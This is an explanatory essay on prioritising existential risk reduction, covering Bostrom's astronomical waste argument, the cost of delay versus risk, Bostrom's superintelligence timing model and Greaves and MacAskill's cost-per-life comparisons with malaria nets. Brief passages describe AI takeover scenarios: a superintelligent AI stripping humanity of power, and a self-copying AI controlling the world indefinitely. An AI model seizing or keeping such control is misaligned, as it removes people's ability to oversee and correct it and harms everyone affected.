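# Prioritising existential risk reduction: cosmic stakes and the role of neglectedness

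## What is being compared and what the terms mean

Existential risk reduction is work to make it less likely that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have become. Some philosophers and donors hold that this work should come before every other charitable cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known argument for this view, which is that a future in space could hold so many lives that reducing the risk of never getting there matters more than getting there sooner. That argument is about goals, and where the next dollar or working year should go is a separate question. Cause prioritisation addresses that question by comparing problems to decide where additional money or work does most good. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited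 resources. According to its entry *Cause prioritization*, the choice between areas has had little study and may matter more than choices within one.

A donor with a million dollars could buy malaria nets, fund work against a pandemic bad enough to end humanity, or fund work on the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on that scale. Which of these does the most good, and does the answer depend on how much money each already receives?

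Nets have the best-supported estimate. In May 2026 GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that this will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death, or roughly 240 deaths for the donor's $1 million. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* supports the estimate with a check against a recent national survey, which found that malaria infections had fallen after earlier campaigns by close to the predicted amount.

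No such check is possible for extinction-level pandemics. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated that reducing the risk would cost between about 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved, depending on the model. Estimates for AI depend at least as much on their assumptions. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis writes that the expected impact of work on AI or pandemics could exceed that of nets, provided the chosen projects are effective.

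### Existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the usual definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome happens, it is called an existential catastrophe.

An engineered disease that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe by extinction. An existential catastrophe can also be a permanent loss of potential without extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) calls this kind of outcome an unrecoverable dystopia and adds unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation does not come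 back. An AI catastrophe could also leave people alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI strips humanity of power and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however horrible, such as Bostrom's example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Greaves points out an awkward consequence: people living just after a global takeover could not be certain that they had witnessed an existential catastrophe, since the regime might still fall. Extinction needs qualifying too. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction counts as a catastrophe. Greaves also argues that extinction need not be a catastrophe if other beings with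 the same capacity for intelligence and feeling took humanity's place.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely equate existential risk with human extinction. A donor comparing their figures with an estimate for AI therefore has to check whether the AI estimate also counts dystopias and loss of control.

### Expected value

Donors cannot know in advance whether a particular grant will prevent a catastrophe, so comparisons use expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a grant that will certainly save 200 lives has an expected value of 200 lives. A grant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. That is five times as much, even though the second grant will almost certainly save no one.

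The figure for nets is also an expected value. GiveWell's figure of 67,000 deaths is a best guess, and the middle half of its range of estimates for the grant's cost-effectiveness spans a factor of about four. But a large net campaign will almost surely save many people, whereas a programme against extinction, such as pandemic work, will most likely make no difference to whether humanity survives.

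### Importance and marginal value

The importance of a problem is how much good solving all of it would do. Marginal value is how much good the next dollar or hour would do, given what people already spend on the problem. The two can differ greatly, as they did after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical relief agency, received donations for the tsunami faster than it could use them. In a statement at the time, MSF put the total at about 41 million euros and judged this enough for the first phase of its work. According to *Post-tsunami*, MSF's financial overview written six months later, the agency began asking donors less than a week after the wave to support its work in places such as Darfur and Congo instead. By the time of the overview, donors had agreed to release 52% of the original money for other emergencies. The disaster was as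 important as before, but a further dollar given to MSF for it could achieve almost nothing more. This was true of MSF's emergency medicine, not of the whole relief effort. The Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough* reported that some other agencies feared the talk of limits would drive away donors they still needed.

Childhood vaccination is a slower example of the same thing. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from a careers charity, cites an estimate that wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved lives in the 2000s for roughly $300 each, in 2025 dollars. The guide puts the cost at around $3,000 per life for the cheapest programmes now. Vaccines still work as well as they did, but large funders such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have funded most of the opportunities, leaving no obvious ones for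 individual donors.

Existing funding can also halve the effect of a gift without making it pointless. GiveWell's grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million of them would not otherwise reach anyone. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria control, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, it can spend the same sum on delivery alone, so more nets go out, but the increase is smaller than 92 million. The grant costs $3 per net bought, but the figure that matters to a donor is the $6 it costs per additional net.

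A donor deciding in 2026 is also adding to a different amount of existing funding from a donor deciding in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that supplied $212 million of the money for the nets, raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge. GiveWell lists among its uncertainties that such a large grant may lead other funders to cut their own spending on malaria.

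### Whose lives count

How bad extinction would be depends on a dispute in ethics about people who do not yet exist.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, adding a good life makes the world better, whether by saving someone or by bringing a new person into existence.

On the person-affecting view, what matters is how well life goes for people who already exist or will exist anyway. Creating another happy person is not in itself an improvement, because nobody would have been worse off if that person had never existed.

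A paper summary of *The case for strong longtermism* says the person-affecting position is about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Counting future generations greatly increases the estimated loss from extinction. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would cut short the lives of the six billion or so people then alive by an average of 40 years each, a loss of about 240 billion years of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie included future generations by assuming that 10 billion people at a time would otherwise live on for 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which makes 16 million billion years of life. The second total is more than 60,000 times the first, and it assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth. Greaves notes that it is unclear what person-affecting views imply about extinction because they come in several versions, so the smaller total is better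 treated as one plausible estimate than as one that holds for all of them.

### Astronomical waste and cosmic stakes

The term "astronomical waste", from the title of Bostrom's paper, has caused some confusion. It originally meant the value lost when expansion into space is delayed, because stars burn down in the meantime and energy that could have supported good lives goes unused. Cosmic stakes are the total value that would be lost if a very large future never came about. A century's delay in reaching the stars would waste some of that value, but extinction beforehand would lose all of it.

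Writers often use "astronomical waste", the term for the cost of delay, to describe outright failure, such as extinction. The EA Forum entry on astronomical waste gives examples, including Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal, who wrote that extinction would be an astronomical waste. The reverse also happens. EA Global (2015), in *Nick Bostrom*, listed a talk called "Astronomical stakes" whose description mentions only the opportunity costs of delay.

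The difference matters because reducing one loss can conflict with reducing the other. Somebody worried about waste has a reason to speed technology up, while somebody worried about the stakes has a reason to slow down any technology that might cause an existential catastrophe. The EA Forum entry roughly estimates that ten years of delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same period means an expected loss of a thousandth.

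### Value per dollar as a product

The donor's question now has a compact form:

*value per dollar = value of the future at stake × change in the probability of securing it per dollar*

MacAskill and Assadi use a nearly identical quantity, (Px − Pb) × Kb. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, Pb is the probability if the same time or money is wasted, and Kb is how good the future would be on average, given survival, in that baseline. They add a separate term for actions that improve the future given survival.

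Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation is an example of this product. They assumed that $250 billion would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century, and that this would remove 1% of the risk of extinction by disease. They rounded the value at stake to 10 million billion years of life. They drew on three sources for the risk itself: an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, an extrapolation from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, and a model of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens. The table divides the effect evenly across the $250 billion to show what each million dollars would buy.

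| Source of the risk estimate | Extinctions expected per century | Fall in probability per $1 million | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | 20 to 800 in a trillion | $0.125 to $5 |
| War and terrorism record | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 2 to 6 in a trillion | $18 to $50 |
| Pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 0.06 to 3 in a trillion | $31 to $1,600 |

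Every row assumes the same value at stake, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the probabilities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume fifty years per life, which puts GiveWell's nets at about $82 per year of life. Pandemic work costs less than that if the probabilities come from the survey or from the record of war and terrorism, but it may cost more or less if they come from the pathogen model. That model depends on a guess that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential, a number its authors call somewhat arbitrary.

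Changing the value at stake can reverse the result. To match 240 deaths averted, a million dollars must lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 800 billion if the future holds 10 million billion years of life. If only Bostrom's 240 billion years for living people count, the same million must lower it by about 1 in 20 million, and even the most favourable row of the table falls short of that some sixty times over. (Better health systems would also prevent ordinary epidemics, a benefit to living people that these sums omit.)

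The table leaves out existing funding. Its third column is an average over a $250 billion programme, but a donor needs to know what the next million would do on top of current spending. The US federal government alone was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no study that measured how far such spending had already cut the risk. Cosmic stakes affect the first factor of the product, the value of the future, while existing funding affects the second, the change in probability. Earlier donors may have paid for the cheapest ways of lowering the risk, and a dollar that only replaces somebody else's does not change the probability, however valuable the future might be.

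## Why the risk of failure outweighs the cost of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is about the value of the future, the first factor in that product. Its first half reads like a case for developing technology as fast as possible, but its second half rejects that conclusion.

### How many lives a delay costs

Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light. Bostrom asks how many people could live on that energy if humanity had already spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He mentions a paper by Milan Cirkovic, who reasoned from the rate at which entropy increases that each century of delay costs at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives (a 1 followed by 46 zeros). That figure assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to use, and no known technology comes close to doing so. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he worked out a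 more cautious figure from three rough numbers:

- The Virgo Supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use the resources around one star to run a computer at 10⁴² operations per second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and simulating its surroundings adds little.

The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

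For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom gives a biological version in which each star supports ten billion ordinary humans. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay loses more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand trillion, but Bostrom's point is only that both are enormous.

The cosmic stakes seem to be a very strong reason for speed. If work on economic growth or engineering brought expansion into space forward by one second, it would add at least ten trillion lives, whereas GiveWell's grant for malaria nets is expected to avert 67,000 deaths.

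### Why safety beats speed

The case for speed fails when we compare the cost of delay with the risk of losing the whole future. Bostrom makes this argument without algebra, though it can be shown with a little.

Suppose that the future after expansion would last *T* years and contain the same number of good lives, *v*, in each of them. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to reach it. The expected number of lives is then *p × T × v*. Safety work that raises the probability of survival by Δp adds *Δp × T × v* lives. A delay of *d* years costs *p × d × v* lives. The gain and the loss are equal when

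*d = Δp × T / p*

(Strictly, the delay also shortens the futures that the safety work rescues, so the divisor should be *p* + Δp. For small changes this makes almost no difference.)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so a billion years is a cautious value for *T*. One percentage point of extra safety is then worth a delay of 10 million years if survival is otherwise almost certain, and 20 million years if the chance of survival is 50%. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". Much smaller gains justify the delays people argue about in practice. Safety work that raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100 million at least makes up for ten lost years.

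The number of lives per year, *v*, cancels out, so the comparison is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ simulated minds or 10²³ humans. The result depends on how long the future is relative to the delay. Population size matters only when a donor compares safety work with something like bed nets, whose benefits do not grow with the size of the future.

Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". His calculation holds *v* fixed, so it leaves out work that would make a surviving future better. This omission matters to the criticism that *Beyond Existential Risk* makes of Maxipok, Bostrom's later rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

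### Which assumptions matter

The argument assumes that future lives will be good on the whole. If they were bad, survival would make things worse and the argument would support the opposite conclusion. Bostrom considers the assumption modest, because people commonly think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide tolerable conditions.

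The argument also requires value to add up, so that a person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy too. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, diversity might be part of what makes a world good, and a population a thousand times larger need not be a thousand times more diverse. The conclusion stands as long as some significant part of what is good keeps adding up, whether that is happiness, friendship, character or beauty. The choice between speed and safety depends on value adding up over time. Somebody who thought that the first thousand years of a flourishing civilisation contained nearly everything worth having would in effect be using a *T* of a thousand years, and a percentage point of safety would then be worth only ten or twenty years of delay.

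Time discounting, or giving benefits less weight the later they come, weakens the conclusion more. Bostrom writes that the conclusion can accommodate some discounting, but a constant yearly rate would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, an endless future is worth only about 100 times its first year. That makes *T* effectively 100 years, so a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies one or two years of delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, since it treats a person's suffering as less important merely because of its date. Bostrom notes that they may have to compromise if actions could affect infinitely many people, a problem he sets aside.

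Safety matters more than speed even if humanity never settles other stars. If better technology would improve life throughout the 1.6 million years on Earth that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still justify delaying that technology by at least 16,000 years.

Bostrom also assumes that people today can change the date of expansion only by years or decades. A delay of half a billion years would be a serious loss, and a permanent delay would itself be an existential catastrophe.

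The formula also assumes that waiting is safe, which may not be true. Suppose that war, disease and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until some new technology removes them. A year's delay would then reduce the expected value of the future by a thousandth, a million times more than the billionth lost through the passage of time. In that case, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only ten or twenty years.

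Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, applied this thought to advanced AI, weighing the continuing risk of a world without it against the one-off risk of launching it. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success, proportionally, by no more than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, it makes sense to wait while the chance of success is rising from 90% to 92% in a year, but not once the annual gain has fallen to a tenth of a percentage point. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Speed matters here only because it may lead to safety sooner, so this does not restore the original case for speed, which rested on the lives lost in the meantime.

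### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

We lose resources by delaying, because stars burn up their fuel and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how quickly galaxies become unreachable.

A light signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach anything that is now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. The signal would never reach anything further away, because the space in between is expanding too fast. Each year the radius of the region shrinks by about one light year and about three galaxies leave it permanently. Ord compares this loss to thousands of stars every second, but it is only about one part in five billion of the total each year.

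The table gives Ord's estimates of the loss. Its last column adds the rise in humanity's chance of survival, from 50%, that would make up for each delay.

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Extra chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 12.5 percentage points |
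| 10 billion years | 80% | no improvement would be enough |

On these figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 100 million years, five times what the earlier formula gave for the same reduction. Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* that receding galaxies do not justify "a grand strategy of haste", because the relevant measure is the share of humanity's potential lost each year, which is very small.

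Wasted starlight may matter even less than lost galaxies. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could exploit black holes would therefore lose little by arriving too late to collect some of the starlight. It might even prefer to wait, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a given store of energy could support far more computation once the universe had cooled for about a trillion years. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works in such cold. If it is possible, the useful future is much longer than a billion years and delay matters even less.

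It is less certain that anyone could make these journeys. A spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to keep working for millions of years, slow down at its destination and then build a settlement. Ord thinks this would take very impressive engineering and that such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. This casts doubt on Bostrom's biological estimate, which does not rely on simulated minds but still puts ten billion people around every star in the supercluster. Speed also matters, because ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at almost the speed of light.

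These limits reduce the total at stake but barely change the share of it lost by waiting. Ord finds that the proportions in the table are much the same for any speed above 2% of the speed of light. Below about 0.2%, a ship could not escape the Milky Way, so distant galaxies would be out of reach from the start and could not be lost by waiting.

Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Recent data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures that expansion, cast some doubt on this. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) reports that the data favour a recent weakening of dark energy. Under one model, given its starting assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that dark energy takes a form that would eventually make the universe contract. But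 the weakening may be only apparent. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated what 20 observers would measure in a universe whose dark energy was constant on average. Because matter is unevenly spread, one of the 20 got results consistent with DESI's.

If the universe collapsed, each year of delay would use up a larger share of the future. But the figure of 10 million years assumes a future of only a billion years, so it would still hold if the collapse came later than that.

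### If only existing people count

For readers who hold a person-affecting view, and so do not count people who would never be born, Bostrom gives a separate argument.

He first supposes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from expansion. Extinction would still cut billions of lives short, a harm he considers roughly as large as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, existential risk is "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and people should work wherever they are best placed to help.

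Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this supposition. A breakthrough in medicine or AI might stop ageing within the lifetime of people already born, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasts. How much those people would gain is unclear. Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically greater well-being than many people of modest means, so extra resources may soon stop helping. But advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of these must fall off sharply. If it does not, even a small chance of such a future is worth an enormous amount to people living now.

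Speed matters again if only existing people count, because they have to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts current deaths at 170,000 a day. At that rate, about 600 million people, or roughly 7% of everyone now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, total utilitarians should accept it without hesitation, but somebody who counts only existing people would conclude that it loses about seven times as much as it gains.

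### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, takes the person-affecting side of the argument much further. He gave it a short section in 2003, and now gives it a whole paper with its own models. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, already lists the point that this perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die.

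Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would end ageing, leaving everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, people live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average with an immediate launch and 40 years with no launch. Launching at once therefore gives longer lives on average at any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

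Never launching is not the only alternative, since safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the best wait as

*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1 in 40) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). The table shows the formula's results for a range of cases.

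| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done. They are usually also short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

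A total utilitarian facing the same choice would wait far longer. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula for existing people gives a wait of eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. If the aim is instead to protect a future of a billion years, and waiting is otherwise safe, the best wait is about 160 years, by which time the risk is around 1 in 100 million. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait falls to 29 years, and the launch risk is then just under 1%.

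The model probably exaggerates how much short waits would harm existing people. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most deaths occur in old age, so relatively few people would die during a short pause. With a more realistic death rate, the best wait in the same example is roughly a decade instead of eight months.

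In Bostrom's analysis, discounting on its own favours a later launch, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one, as does giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could drive development underground or become a permanent ban, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

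Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That fairly describes many of the paper's results, but they come from one moral perspective, which Bostrom adopts deliberately. A footnote repeats his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best when future generations count. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse the question with future generations included as well, but had set that aside for future work "which might never get done". His emphasis has moved towards people alive today, but he has not withdrawn the earlier argument.

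### From a goal to a budget

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual expansion outweighs any effect on its date. That is right for a total utilitarian who accepts his assumptions. But in the abstract he goes further and says utilitarians should focus all their efforts on safety. This follows only if those efforts change the probability and do more good that way than they could elsewhere, a premise the paper does not supply.

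The calculation leaves out money. Suppose that a $10 million grant would cut existential risk by one in a million if nobody else were working on the problem, but by only one in 100 million after many similar grants. The grant would be worth a delay of at least 1,000 years in the first case and at least ten years in the second. The reduction in risk would outweigh any realistic gain in speed in the first case and most such gains in the second, so the ranking of the two goals hardly changes. But each dollar buys a hundredth as much safety in the second case, so the same $10 million might do more good against a different existential risk that nobody has funded.

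## From the size of the future to lives saved per dollar

Turning Bostrom's goal into advice about spending requires an estimate of how much risk a given sum of money removes. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to estimate this for asteroids, pandemics and AI. They defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future (everything more than about a century away) are the most important feature of our most important decisions. They look most closely at how a society should spend money that could go to any cause.

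They compare the most good that money can do for the near future with the most it can do for the far future. Suppose that some way of spending helps the far future many times more than the best near-term option helps the near future, and does no net harm in the near future. A society that wants to do the most good can then choose mainly on the basis of far-future effects. A single example is enough to establish this, so they do not have to find the best possible project.

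Malaria nets are the near-term benchmark. At about $4,000 per life, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. The figure for GiveWell's 2026 grant is almost the same. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a more speculative project might do more good in the near term, and they leave out work for farmed animals because it would require comparing species. They also assume that nets would save lives just as cheaply if society spent far more on them. This assumption favours nets, since cheap opportunities run out, as they did with vaccination.

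### Three estimates of how many people will live

The number of future lives is the number of centuries civilisation lasts multiplied by the number of lives in each century. Estimates of the average lifespan of a mammal species range from half a million to six million years, so a million years is one possible guess for humanity. With ten billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion.

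The total is much larger if people settle other planets, or if conscious beings can exist as software. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*

| Where civilisation lives | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital people | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
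| Solar System, with digital people | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Nobody knows which of these is nearest the truth, so Greaves and MacAskill work with three figures for the expected number of future lives:

- Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider the least that anyone could reasonably believe. A 0.1% chance that biological humans fill the Solar System is enough to produce it.
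- Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. This corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of the same scenario, with no chance at all of digital people or of settlement further away.
- Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes that nobody leaves Earth and that digital people never exist.

Unlikely but very large futures dominate these averages. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But adding a 1% chance of a future with a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted estimate by 100. Newberry's own expected number is about 10³⁰, a million times the main estimate.

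The restricted estimate is for readers who do not want such remote possibilities to determine the answer. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that ten billion people live per century for the billion years that Earth should remain habitable. Even this estimate assumes that humanity can expect a very long future if it survives this century, an assumption that the philosopher David Thorstad disputes.

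### What $100 buys

Each of the three calculations multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the share of that chance the spending would remove, then divides by the cost.

In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It had also tracked every asteroid of ten kilometres or more across 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill take their assumptions about these larger asteroids from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* The record of past impacts suggests that one hits Earth in a given century with a probability of about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes that 1% of such impacts would cause extinction, and that advance warning would prevent 5% of those extinctions, because people could deflect the asteroid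 or stock shelters with food. The survey therefore reduced the risk of extinction by

*1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 3 billion.*

Further searching would reduce the risk much less, because astronomers have already found most of the asteroids. The remaining chance of a large impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Newberry roughly estimates that finding almost all the rest would cost $1.2 billion. Under the same two assumptions, this would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion. A dollar spent before 2012 reduced the risk about 1,700 times as much as a new dollar would.

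For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion health programme, which cuts the risk of extinction by disease by 1%. They ignore the conference survey and average the two lower risk estimates to get 1 in 22,000 over the next century. Cutting that risk by 1% reduces it by 1 in 2.2 million. They consider this conservative because $250 billion is at the top of the range of likely costs and the programme is not designed specifically to prevent extinction.

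For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, a reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

The table gives the expected number of lives that each $100 saves or adds.

| Spending | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
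|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection, $71 million to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Asteroid detection, next $1.2 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness, $250 billion | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, all four kinds of spending do better than nets. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection is about 900 times worse than nets and pandemic preparedness is slightly worse. The early asteroid survey does twice as well as nets, but that money has already been spent. AI safety does 4,000 times better than nets. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument succeeds even on the restricted estimate. For money not yet spent, however, this depends entirely on the AI calculation.

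The results for asteroids and pandemics are also sensitive to the inputs. Newberry puts the total cost of asteroid detection up to about 2019 at $600 million, not $71 million, and at that price even the past work saves only 0.006 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate. For the next $1.2 billion, Newberry gives a cost of just under $1,800 per life, which would be more cost-effective than nets, whereas the figure in the table implies about $3.6 million per life. The two figures differ because Newberry counts every large impact as an extinction and assumes that detection would prevent all of them, leaving out the 1% and 5% factors that Newberry applies to past spending. Greaves and MacAskill restore those factors.

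The restricted estimate for pandemic preparedness ranges from 0.0006 to eight lives saved per $100, depending on which of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's risk estimates it is based on.

### Why the effects are supposed to last

All the longtermist figures in the table multiply a change in this century's risk by the number of lives that might follow. This is valid only if the effect of the spending lasts as long as those lives do, and the effects of most actions seem to fade or become impossible to predict. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers the possibility that human societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, so that tiny differences now lead to very large differences later. If so, we could not predictably influence the far future, because we cannot measure the present precisely enough.

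Greaves and MacAskill agree that the expected effects of many decisions "wash out". Their exceptions involve what they call persistent states. A persistent state is a condition that the world, once in it, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. An action can have lasting expected effects if

- there are at least two persistent states, and one is much better than the other;
- the world is not yet in either, but may settle into one of them in the foreseeable future;
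- the action changes the probability of ending up in the better one.

Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. Survival also persists, though less securely. A programme that prevents extinction has to work only once, rather than steer events for a million years, because later generations would descend from the people who survived.

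AI control of the world could be another persistent state, whether the AI took power or inherited it from an authoritarian leader. The AI would not age and could copy itself, so its goals might shape civilisation for as long as civilisation lasted. The population might still be enormous, but people would have worse lives. Preventing this outcome could therefore matter even to somebody who sees no loss in people never being born.

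Disasters short of extinction may also reduce the population permanently. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that the future is vast and that future lives count equally, but they question the assumption that population recovers from anything short of extinction. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the world's people and destroys half its factories, farmland and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages stay the same, and standard economic models predict that survivors will have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population then stays permanently at half the size it would have been. It does recover in the Malthusian model, where natural resources set a ceiling and people have more children whenever numbers fall below it. But in that model, a permanent increase in resources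 would permanently raise the population, so preventing extinction is still not the only way to add people to the far future.

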